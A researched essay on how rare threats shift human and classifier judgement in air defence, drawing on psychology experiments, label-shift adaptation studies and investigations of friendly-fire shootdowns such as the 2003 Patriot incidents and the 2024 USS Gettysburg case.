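In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 48 Harvard students to judge whether computer-generated faces were a threat. The researchers made a scale of 60 faces by blending those that earlier raters had found least and most threatening. Each student made 800 judgements, seeing a face for half a second and then pressing a key for "threat" or "no threat". For one group, half of the faces shown always came from the threatening end of the scale. For the other group, that share started at 50%, began to fall after 200 faces and stayed at 6% from the 351st face onwards. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

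By the last 200 faces, students in the second group were judging faces as threatening that they would have judged harmless at the start. The first group's judgements did not change. The researchers use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for people's tendency to widen a category when examples of it become rare.

For an air-defence crew, this would further reduce the share of alarms that are right when threats are rare. The example detector had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 1% of its alarms in the truce were right. If a crew's false-alarm rate doubled from 1% to 2% because its idea of a threat had widened, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be right.

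Levari and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect in experiments with dots that ranged from purple to blue. It persisted when they warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five who did so best. In the version closest to a ceasefire, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% in a single step, and the effect was about as large as after a gradual decline. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed their idea of blue. A crew used to seeing few threats might therefore fail to flag some ambiguous attackers when a war resumes.

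These variations used only dots, so they don't show whether a warning would help people who are judging threats. Unlike radar tracks, which either belong to an attacker or don't, the faces had no correct answer. Their "threateningness" was an average of other people's ratings, so the experiment shows that the students' standard moved but not how many mistakes they made.

A likely explanation is that people judge each item against others they have seen recently. Once clear threats disappear, an ambiguous object is the most threatening one they see. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites a 2022 experiment by Levari that supports this. When the experiment made one category rarer but also extended its range, ambiguous items kept their relative position, and people's judgements shifted less or not at all. Regularly showing crews recordings of unmistakable attacks might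 keep their standard steady in the same way, but this is a guess.

Results are less uniform outside the original laboratory. A study of 419 young women found that they judged more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common on the screen. Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology papers, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The replicators suspect that the design was at fault because it rarely showed the images on which judgements were most likely to shift, so their result is weak evidence either way. According to Albrecht and Spektor, other work found the effect for women's bodies but not for men's. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that older adults in particular seem not to show it. An army therefore can't assume that every operator's standard will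 drift, or drift by the same amount.

### Why people also miss rare targets

A larger body of research has found the opposite error, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others asked volunteers to search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, the volunteers missed considerably more of the weapons. In this low-prevalence effect, people become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target and give up the search sooner. The effect has been found in radiologists and airport screeners as well as in students.

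People seem to miss rare targets more often even when the targets are dangerous. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports two experiments that compared threatening objects with harmless ones. In both, volunteers missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, whether or not the targets were threatening.

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, suspected that feedback explained why rarity makes people see too many targets in some experiments and too few in others. In their main experiment, 51 online volunteers judged blue and purple dots in two sessions of 600 trials each. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials in both sessions, but only in one did the computer tell volunteers after each answer whether it was right. Once blue became rare, volunteers called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue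 without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed, which means their decision threshold had moved.

The researchers attribute the difference to what people monitor. Without feedback, people can only notice how often they give each answer. When targets become rare, they keep answering "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. With feedback, they can see their errors, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare because most objects are harmless. They therefore become stricter and start to miss real targets.

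A second experiment, with 48 volunteers and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes, produced the same split, except that volunteers who did the feedback session first did not widen their category in the session without feedback. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had just learned. In a separate study, fingerprint examiners who got feedback missed more matches when matches were rare, but without feedback their judgements did not shift in either direction. The low-prevalence effect is the more robust of the two, and in a pilot by Lyu and colleagues it was twice as large as the widening.

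The error a crew is likely to make in a truce therefore depends partly on whether it later learns what each aircraft was. During the war, the crew can tell, because a missed drone explodes and a destroyed one leaves wreckage. In the first weeks of a ceasefire, a suspicious aircraft often flies out of range and nobody tells the crew whose it was. People tend to count more things as threats under these conditions. Later, a monitoring mission may begin to report what each aircraft was. The crew then learns that nearly all its suspicions were wrong, which could make it less likely to raise false alarms but more likely to miss a real attack. Engineers need these same reports to estimate the new base rate.

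The errors operators make also depend on the task. An operator searching a screen full of tracks can stop looking too soon. An operator judging a single track that the computer has already flagged doesn't have to search, but can still require too much or too little evidence before treating it as a threat. The same crew might therefore miss a drone at the edge of the screen and overreact to an aircraft the computer has flagged.

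### Habits that outlast frequent attacks

In most of these experiments, targets became rare within a single session. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) examined what people carry over from one session to another, which is closer to the position of a crew going from war into a truce. Using a medical app, 803 people from 78 countries judged whether photographs of skin marks showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 photographs, 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and was run with or without feedback.

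When people received feedback during a block, they were readier to say "cancer" in the next block if the first had contained many cancers, and more reluctant if it had contained few. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The carry-over did not fade measurably during the second block, or when a day or more passed between blocks. Wolfe compares it to education. The 54 doctors in the study were no less prone to it than the students, though only one of the doctors was a dermatologist.

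A long air campaign resembles an experimental block with many targets and plenty of feedback. If the result carries over, a crew will enter the truce too ready to see attackers, even before its idea of a threat has had time to widen. This comparison needs caution because the effect was small to moderate, the rarer condition still had one cancer in five photographs, and each block lasted minutes. Months of raids could leave a much stronger habit, or one that a different kind of briefing would easily undo.

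Lyu and colleagues suggest two possible ways to keep doctors from missing rare disease. Supervisors could slip known cases into a radiologist's workload and give feedback on those, though the effects of such intermittent feedback are unknown. Or doctors could begin with a practice block of frequent targets and feedback. Before a shift in a truce, a practice run full of attackers would make the crew more likely to fire. Practice on mostly harmless traffic would make the crew less likely to fire, but it would also miss more attacks. The commander should therefore choose the mix in a training simulator by deciding which error is preferable, weighing the same harms as when setting the firing threshold.

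### An identification aid that recognises only friends

Operators usually judge objects with the help of an automated aid, and they have to decide how far to trust it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, using a simulated version of the aids that soldiers use to avoid fratricide. Like IFF, such an aid can confirm only friends. When a target does not answer, the aid reports "unknown", which can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken radio.

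In the experiment, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately to the aid's reliability. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with how reliable they believed it was. The researchers concluded that users should know how reliable such a system is.

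A ceasefire changes that figure even if the device works perfectly. Suppose that in wartime 80 of every 100 targets that fail to answer are hostile. Once civilians return, perhaps one in 100 is. The aid shows "unknown" in both cases, but a soldier who learned during the war that "unknown" usually meant "enemy" would now usually be wrong. This experiment suggests that giving soldiers a new figure at the start of each shift would help, if anyone can estimate it. The sample was small and the targets were on a screen, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much it would help a patrol at night. Misplaced trust in a machine's label was also a concern with the Patriot crews of 2003.

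### From volunteers to gun crews

The rarest targets in these experiments made up between 2% and 20% of trials. If attackers made up only one in 10,000, most sessions of 800 trials would contain none, so applying the results to a truce means extrapolating far beyond the rates tested. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, while a crew may wait months for an attack.

The volunteers faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas a gunner who misses a drone may die, and one who shoots down an ambulance aircraft may face trial and restart a war. Fear of an attack would probably make a crew readier to fire, and fear of blame might make it slower. Fatigue could cut a search short or make people accept whatever the computer suggests. The experiments did not vary fear or fatigue, and we cannot safely assume that these pressures merely enlarge the effects seen in students. Crews also work in teams,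 with orders and several sensors, and can often take longer than half a second to decide, and some of these differences may protect them.

Judgements shifted even though the objects looked the same and the stakes were trivial. This narrower point does carry over to crews, whose standards can shift even when they are neither frightened nor badly trained.

### Rescaled scores compared with retrained models

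A model with fixed weights does not drift like this. It gives the same object the same score before and after a truce, which is why its scores need correcting. If engineers keep training it on new data, it will shift too, but differently from people who get no feedback. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two classes, one of which became rare halfway through the training data. In a test where that class was still rare, the network was 94% accurate overall but found only 61% of the rare class, compared with practically all of the common class. Training that rewards correct answers favours the common class when the evidence is ambiguous, so a detector retrained on truce traffic would tend to classify ambiguous objects as harmless.

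Engineers therefore have to choose between rescaling the old model's scores with the correction formula and training a new model. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) compared the two methods on public photograph collections in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. They trained image classifiers on one mix of classes, tested them on another, and gave both methods the true class shares of the new mix. In the table, "uneven" means that a few classes supply most of the images.

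| Photographs and change in class shares | Accuracy with no adjustment | With rescaled scores | With retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, uneven to even | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100, even to uneven | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

Rescaling performed best in every case, and it takes seconds. The researchers ran the retraining only once per case, so the exact gaps are uncertain. More importantly, they retrained the models on the same photographs as before, in new proportions. The result therefore applies only to pure label shift and is no reason to avoid retraining when a truce brings aircraft that the old data lacked.

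Rescaling did worse when the researchers had to estimate the new shares. With the simplest confusion-matrix estimate, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 34.3% to 19.0%, far below the accuracy without rescaling, partly because the estimates could be negative. Sipka and colleagues replaced the calculation with a search restricted to possible shares, and the better of their two versions raised accuracy to 35.9%. They advise against estimating the shares from an extremely small number of examples, and a battery has extremely few on the first day of a ceasefire.

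*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) improves the estimates with a method that works through the objects one at a time.

1. Take the objects about which the classifier is most confident, and count how many it assigns to each class. This gives a first estimate of the new shares.
2. Go through the remaining objects from the most to the least confident. Correct each score with the current estimate, add the resulting label to the count, and update the estimate.
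3. Use the final estimate to correct all the scores once more, and count the classes again.

On two standard image collections, this method usually beat the older ones when the engineers had first calibrated the classifier well. The tests used 50 randomly drawn changes at each level of severity. Under severe change on one collection, for example, the method's error was about a third lower than that of the expectation-maximisation loop. With uncalibrated scores, a confusion-matrix method often did better.

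The first step could fail in a truce because it relies on confident answers being almost always right. In the truce month of the running example, about 100 harmless objects set off the alarm along with one attacker. If the classifier were equally confident about all of them, the count would start from a base rate near 1%, a hundred times too high.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when the class shares changed severely, rescaling the scores slightly raised accuracy but greatly lowered average recall. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier correctly identifies, and the average gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The rescaled classifier was right more often because it wrongly assigned fewer cases to rare classes, but it also missed more of their real members. This result matters more for weapons than the ranking of methods does. The researchers conclude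 that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

In a truce, attackers are the rare class. Some of the lost recall comes from the decision rule, because these tests assign each object to its most probable class, which treats all errors as equally serious. A battery that set its threshold by how serious it judged each kind of error to be would get a different balance of errors. It would still miss more attacks than before the correction, and the commander should see how many more before approving the change.

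### Measuring what a correction costs

Accuracy is a poor measure for such a decision because, when attackers are rare, a system can miss all of them and still classify almost every object correctly. Medicine has the same problem with rare diseases, and Flores and colleagues criticise the two measures it usually uses, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that each class is as common in the test data as it is where the model will be used. AUC describes how a model would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated, so a model can have a high AUC even when its scores are far off.

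Their alternative starts from a count of correct decisions in which some decisions matter more than others. Applied to a battery, with b and b′ for the old and new base rates and C_w and C_m for the costs of a wrongful engagement and a missed attack, it works like this:

1. Correct the scores of labelled wartime objects for the assumed truce base rate.
2. Apply the threshold that follows from the two costs.
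3. Count each attacker correctly engaged with a weight of b′/b.
4. Count each harmless object correctly left alone with a weight of (C_w/C_m) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b).

If the base rate of attackers falls from one half to one in 10,000, and a wrongful engagement is five times as bad as a missed attack, each attacker in the wartime records gets a weight of 0.0002 and each harmless object a weight of about 10. One correctly spared object then matters as much as about 50,000 correctly engaged attackers. A truce evaluation therefore depends heavily on the wartime records of harmless objects, which are probably the least carefully labelled part of the data.

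Flores and colleagues average a related score over a range of class shares. An army could use this average to compare an uncorrected, a rescaled and a retrained model before any of them controls a weapon. The method assumes label shift, so it can't show how a model would classify a type of aircraft missing from the wartime records. The image benchmarks can't show this either, because none of them tested a drone or aircraft classifier on radar tracks from a new place or period.

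### Who labels the new data

Before engineers can retrain a model on unfamiliar harmless objects, people have to collect and label examples. The experiments on people suggest that this step can bring back the bias it was supposed to remove. This is an inference from separate lines of research, because no experiment described here followed military annotators as attacks became rarer.

During the war, annotators see a steady supply of real attackers. In the truce, they go through hours of footage of survey drones, crop-sprayers and delivery vans, and they seldom learn what an ambiguous object was. These are the conditions in which students widened their idea of a threat. If the annotators widen theirs too, they will mark as hostile some objects they would have marked harmless a year earlier. The retrained model then learns to classify such objects as attackers.

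Even a slight widening of the "attacker" label would matter, because real attackers are so rare that a few mislabelled aircraft could outnumber them. Suppose that 10,000 truce objects include one attacker and 200 ambiguous but harmless aircraft, and that annotators label 10% of the ambiguous ones as attackers. The "attacker" class then has 21 members, 20 of them harmless, and the base rate calculated from these labels is 21 times too high. A test on other footage labelled by the same people would not expose the problem, because the test labels would contain the same kind of mistake.

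The effect could be weaker in practice, because annotators can replay a clip, consult a colleague and work from written definitions, whereas the students had half a second and their own idea of a threat. If supervisors regularly correct the annotators' false alarms, the low-prevalence effect may become the stronger influence. Annotators would then miss real attackers, and a model trained on their labels would be too slow to fire.

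An army could check for either drift by using the design of the original experiment. Every few weeks, annotators would label the same old clips, mixed with new ones, and supervisors would see whether their answers had changed. Labels based on outcomes, as shown by a flight plan, a landing site or an observer's report, would be better still because they don't depend on how threatening an object looked. Annotators could label objects without such a record "unknown", and engineers could leave them out of the training set. This keeps out doubtful labels, but it also removes many of the ambiguous objects that the model most needs in its training.

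## What investigations of wartime friendly fire found

The crews who shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and over the Red Sea in 2024 dealt with live missiles and real attackers, unlike the volunteers in these experiments. Official investigators later worked out in some detail why the crews fired. Neither case involved a trained model or a truce, but both can still show whether designers, commanders or crews expected more attacks than came, and how much that expectation mattered compared with broken equipment, poor communications and too little training.

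### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

In the 2003 campaign, the US Army used its Patriot batteries against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew fired at what its display showed as an anti-radiation missile. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, and the Patriot missile killed both people on board.

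The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which shared information with the US Army's investigators.

1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. There is no firm evidence that it answered a single query after that. The board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
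2. The pilot flew home at the published speed and height. Those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.
3. At about 18,000 feet the Tornado began its descent towards the air base. Its flight path now matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.
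5. The track now met every criterion. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The crew made this decision with little outside help because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected that the poor link had made it harder for the crew to get the Mode 1 codes.

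The classification criteria come closest to an inflated threat prior. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The breadth of such criteria depends on a guess about what is likely to fly at a battery. Criteria broad enough to cover every type of anti-radiation missile will also match more friendly aircraft.

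In this campaign the guess was badly wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how people and the system worked together, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. The only target that a US crew fired at as an anti-radiation missile was therefore one of those aircraft, the Tornado.

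The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Yet a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board put the decision time at a minute, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, which would be too short for a radio call. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley's team had read documents from the US inquiries, and the two may have started counting at different moments.

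The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, but it concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, so the broken IFF was a necessary cause. But IFF sets fail in every campaign, and a battery has to cope with that. Under tighter criteria, the battery might have classed the same silent Tornado only as unidentified. An inflated threat prior therefore explains a good part of this accident. That prior came from the rules and training rather than from long experience of attacks, since the war had only just begun.

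The crew fired in self-defence and complied with its rules of engagement. Commanders in a truce commonly limit a battery to self-defence, but such an order would not have stopped this crew from firing. The board found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had classed it as a missile aimed at the battery.

### A safeguard that led to the next shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they set this up and how it failed. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still classify objects and choose targets, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready.

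Then electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion level, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a PAC-3, which steers by its own seeker at the end of its flight and destroys a target by colliding with it. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

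Shorter accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, say that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, the false track did not come from the aircraft, and an inflated threat prior explains this accident less well than it explains the Tornado shootdown. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, so a new track of one was believable, and a better estimate of how often Iraq fired them would not have changed the effect of making the launchers ready. Interference and a misunderstood control setting explain most of this accident.

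The accident is still relevant to recalibration because it began with an attempt to recalibrate the system. Commanders had changed one setting to make it harder for the system to fire but left another on automatic. The tactical director either did not know that the second setting was on automatic or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

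### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, reviewed Patriot's record across the whole campaign. In 30 days, nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). The board put the ratio of these friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one.

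The board judged Patriot's way of operating a poor match for these conditions. The system was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust its software. An army would need both under heavy missile attack. The Army considered the rate of wrong shots unacceptable because they made up two of 11 engagements, or 18%, even though this was only about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties. The table keeps the friendly traffic and the two wrong shots constant and changes only the number of enemy missiles, assuming that the batteries engage every one.

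| Enemy missiles in 41,000 friendly sorties | Wrong shots | Share of engagements that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 (an invented heavy attack) | 2 | 0.2% |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

Few commanders would slow the system down to prevent two errors while 900 missiles are coming in, but when there are no incoming missiles, every engagement is an error, however rare.

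The figure of one in 20,000 is a rate per sortie, which is not the same as a rate per radar encounter. Some flights never came within range of a Patriot, and others passed several of the 60 or so batteries. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the error rate per observation was one in a million. Neither measure fits the F/A-18 accident well, because it started with interference, which may depend more on how many radars are operating than on how many aircraft are flying. The rate per sortie is also uncertain because there were only two accidents. If they happened at random, a true rate anywhere between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000 sorties would be consistent with them. None of this affects the last row of the table, because when nobody is attacking, any target a battery fires at is harmless.

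Given the same traffic figures, a silent IFF was weak evidence of an enemy missile. The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, but its public summary gives no failure rate. If IFF failed on one sortie in 1,000, there were 41 silent friendly flights in the campaign, compared with nine enemy missiles. If it failed on one in 100, there were 410. At either rate, a silent track would have been a friendly aircraft far more often than a missile, so the other classification criteria had to be very good. The Tornado was classified using the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad.

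The board also blamed weak connections between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft. Commanders tended to assume that these systems shared their data, when a battery could be operating almost alone. Better links would have told a crew which particular aircraft was friendly, which a lower threat prior could not do. A US pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, which suggests that the problem was wider than Patriot's software.

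### Why crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, and described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the study. The team read inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. A case study like this, made after the event, can suggest causes but cannot measure how much each contributed.

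Hawley traces part of the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers said that its designers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could assume that a nuclear war had begun, so they could tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower in cluttered and ambiguous airspace. Hawley believes the Army never fully grasped the difference.

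When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not control each step of those engagements in time. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the system and kept relying on the automatic mode. An expectation of mass attack that engineers had written into a different weapon was thus still present in Patriot about 30 years later. It got there through reused logic and habit, without any training data.

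Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but training and procedures did not take this into account. Crews practised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Vane saw the result as an "absolute trust in automation". A crew with that much trust adopts whatever assumption the designers built in about how common attacks are, and its own estimate hardly matters. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

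Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Army's board of inquiry had also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board criticised both the training and the reliance on automation.

### What the reforms achieved

The quickest reform came after the F/A-18 was lost. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign and so hit no more friendly aircraft. But no more ballistic missiles came either, so it is unknown how many attacks the restriction would have let through. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and that similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

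For the longer term, Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, make the final decision to fire, and that it train crews to a much higher level of expertise. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and exercises with confusing situations that nobody had briefed the crews about. The British recommendations concentrated on identification friend or foe (IFF), and included a check by radio with a controlling authority after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

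The Army developed new software and tried out a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would take over firing decisions from two people in a van. Hawley reports that in the first operational test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" and resembled those of 2003. The test unit had been poorly trained, so it is unclear whether the new design was at fault or the crews had not learned to use it. The later request to release the software to units mostly left out these human problems.

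Some changes were still in place in 2017. More people checked each decision to fire, and crews learned how to question the computer's classification and practised on incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, as they may well do in a ceasefire. Nobody appears to have published a count of wrongful engagements per friendly track before and after the reforms, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

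### USS Gettysburg and the aircraft that should have landed

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up to stop a mistake) on the cruiser. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, and accounts of it come from journalists who quoted the 152-page report and attended a Navy briefing.

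The strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen that night. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but its officers had not helped plan the attack. Its watch team did not understand the timing or how the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. Commanders then switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

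As the jets came back, the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre was changing. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also malfunctioning and that the people on watch did not know.

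The watch team also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two approaching Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles. The cruiser fired at both within about a minute. The first crew ejected before the missile hit, and the missile aimed at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a radio call of "Stop shooting at us".

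It was reasonable for the crew to expect attacks, because Houthi forces had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had fired at this strike group that night. The larger mistake was believing that every friendly jet was on deck. This left hardly any harmless explanation for an object flying towards the ships, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the danger. A crew can therefore inflate its threat prior by assuming too few harmless objects as well as too many attackers. A battery without information about the first observer flights of a truce could make the same mistake.

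Long exposure to raids is unlikely to have shaped this crew's judgement. TWZ reports that the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days before the shootdown, and that Gettysburg, which had been operating separately, had returned there three days before it. Air Force Times says the carrier had been there for ten days, but it also says the cruiser arrived four days after the carrier, on 18 December, which would put the carrier's arrival about a week before the shootdown. The crew's expectations must have come largely from briefings, training and that night's attack, so bringing in fresh crews is not enough to prevent this kind of error.

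Investigators gave more weight to equipment and training than to what the crew expected. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly and in several ways. Navy officials told reporters that part of the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. They did not say how much these measures had reduced misidentifications.

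Despite these faults, the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The crew's exaggerated expectation of attack probably contributed to the accident, but it arose because they lacked information about friendly flights and didn't know that the ship's IFF was faulty.

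The two mistaken shots had common causes. A faulty IFF system and a false belief about friendly traffic affect every track at once, so a crew that is wrong about one aircraft is likely to be wrong about the next. An average such as one wrong shot in 20,000 sorties doesn't show that errors cluster in this way. In a truce, a badly set system might cause no trouble for weeks and then fire at several aircraft within minutes.

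### Two cases from 2026 without final findings

Two friendly-fire cases from the war between the United States and Iran are useful mainly as comparisons, because neither appears to have a final public finding. In March 2026, early in the war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while other press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. A ground crew works from radar tracks and the computer's classification, whereas a pilot may also see the target and depends on different communications and orders. Until an official account establishes who fired, no one can say which expectations influenced the decision. The loss of three aircraft to the same ally suggests a shared cause, as with Gettysburg. That cause might have been an IFF fault, missing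 information about friendly flights or a general expectation of Iranian attack, but the public evidence does not show which.

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after its pilot ejected. Two days later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and said a full investigation was under way. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it.

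Central Command also said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched several drones and missiles before the incident. That means the pilot who fired had reason to expect attackers, but it is not a finding about the cause. The F-16 was the first fighter lost in the war for months. US forces were mainly enforcing a blockade and guiding merchant ships, although Iranian attacks on shipping had increased over the previous two months. That mixture of routine traffic and occasional attacks is closer to a shaky ceasefire than the opening days in Iraq or Kuwait were. The case supports no judgement about the threat prior yet, but it could become valuable if investigators publish what the pilot who fired knew about friendly flights and whether IFF was working.

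Future cases may also be harder to find. On 6 December the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone counting such accidents from official statements will have to search for both terms.

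## Incidents between war and peace, and the opposite error of expecting too little

The Patriot crews of 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew in 2024 faced real attackers in the air. An American cruiser in 1988, a US fighter patrol in 1994 and an Iranian missile crew in 2020 shot down civilian or friendly aircraft when no aircraft was attacking them. None of these three forces was in a full-scale war with the enemy it thought it was shooting at, so their cases resemble a truce more closely than the invasion of Iraq does. American forces made the opposite error in Beirut in 1983, in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and at a base in Jordan in 2024, each time expecting too little danger and missing a real attack.

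### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

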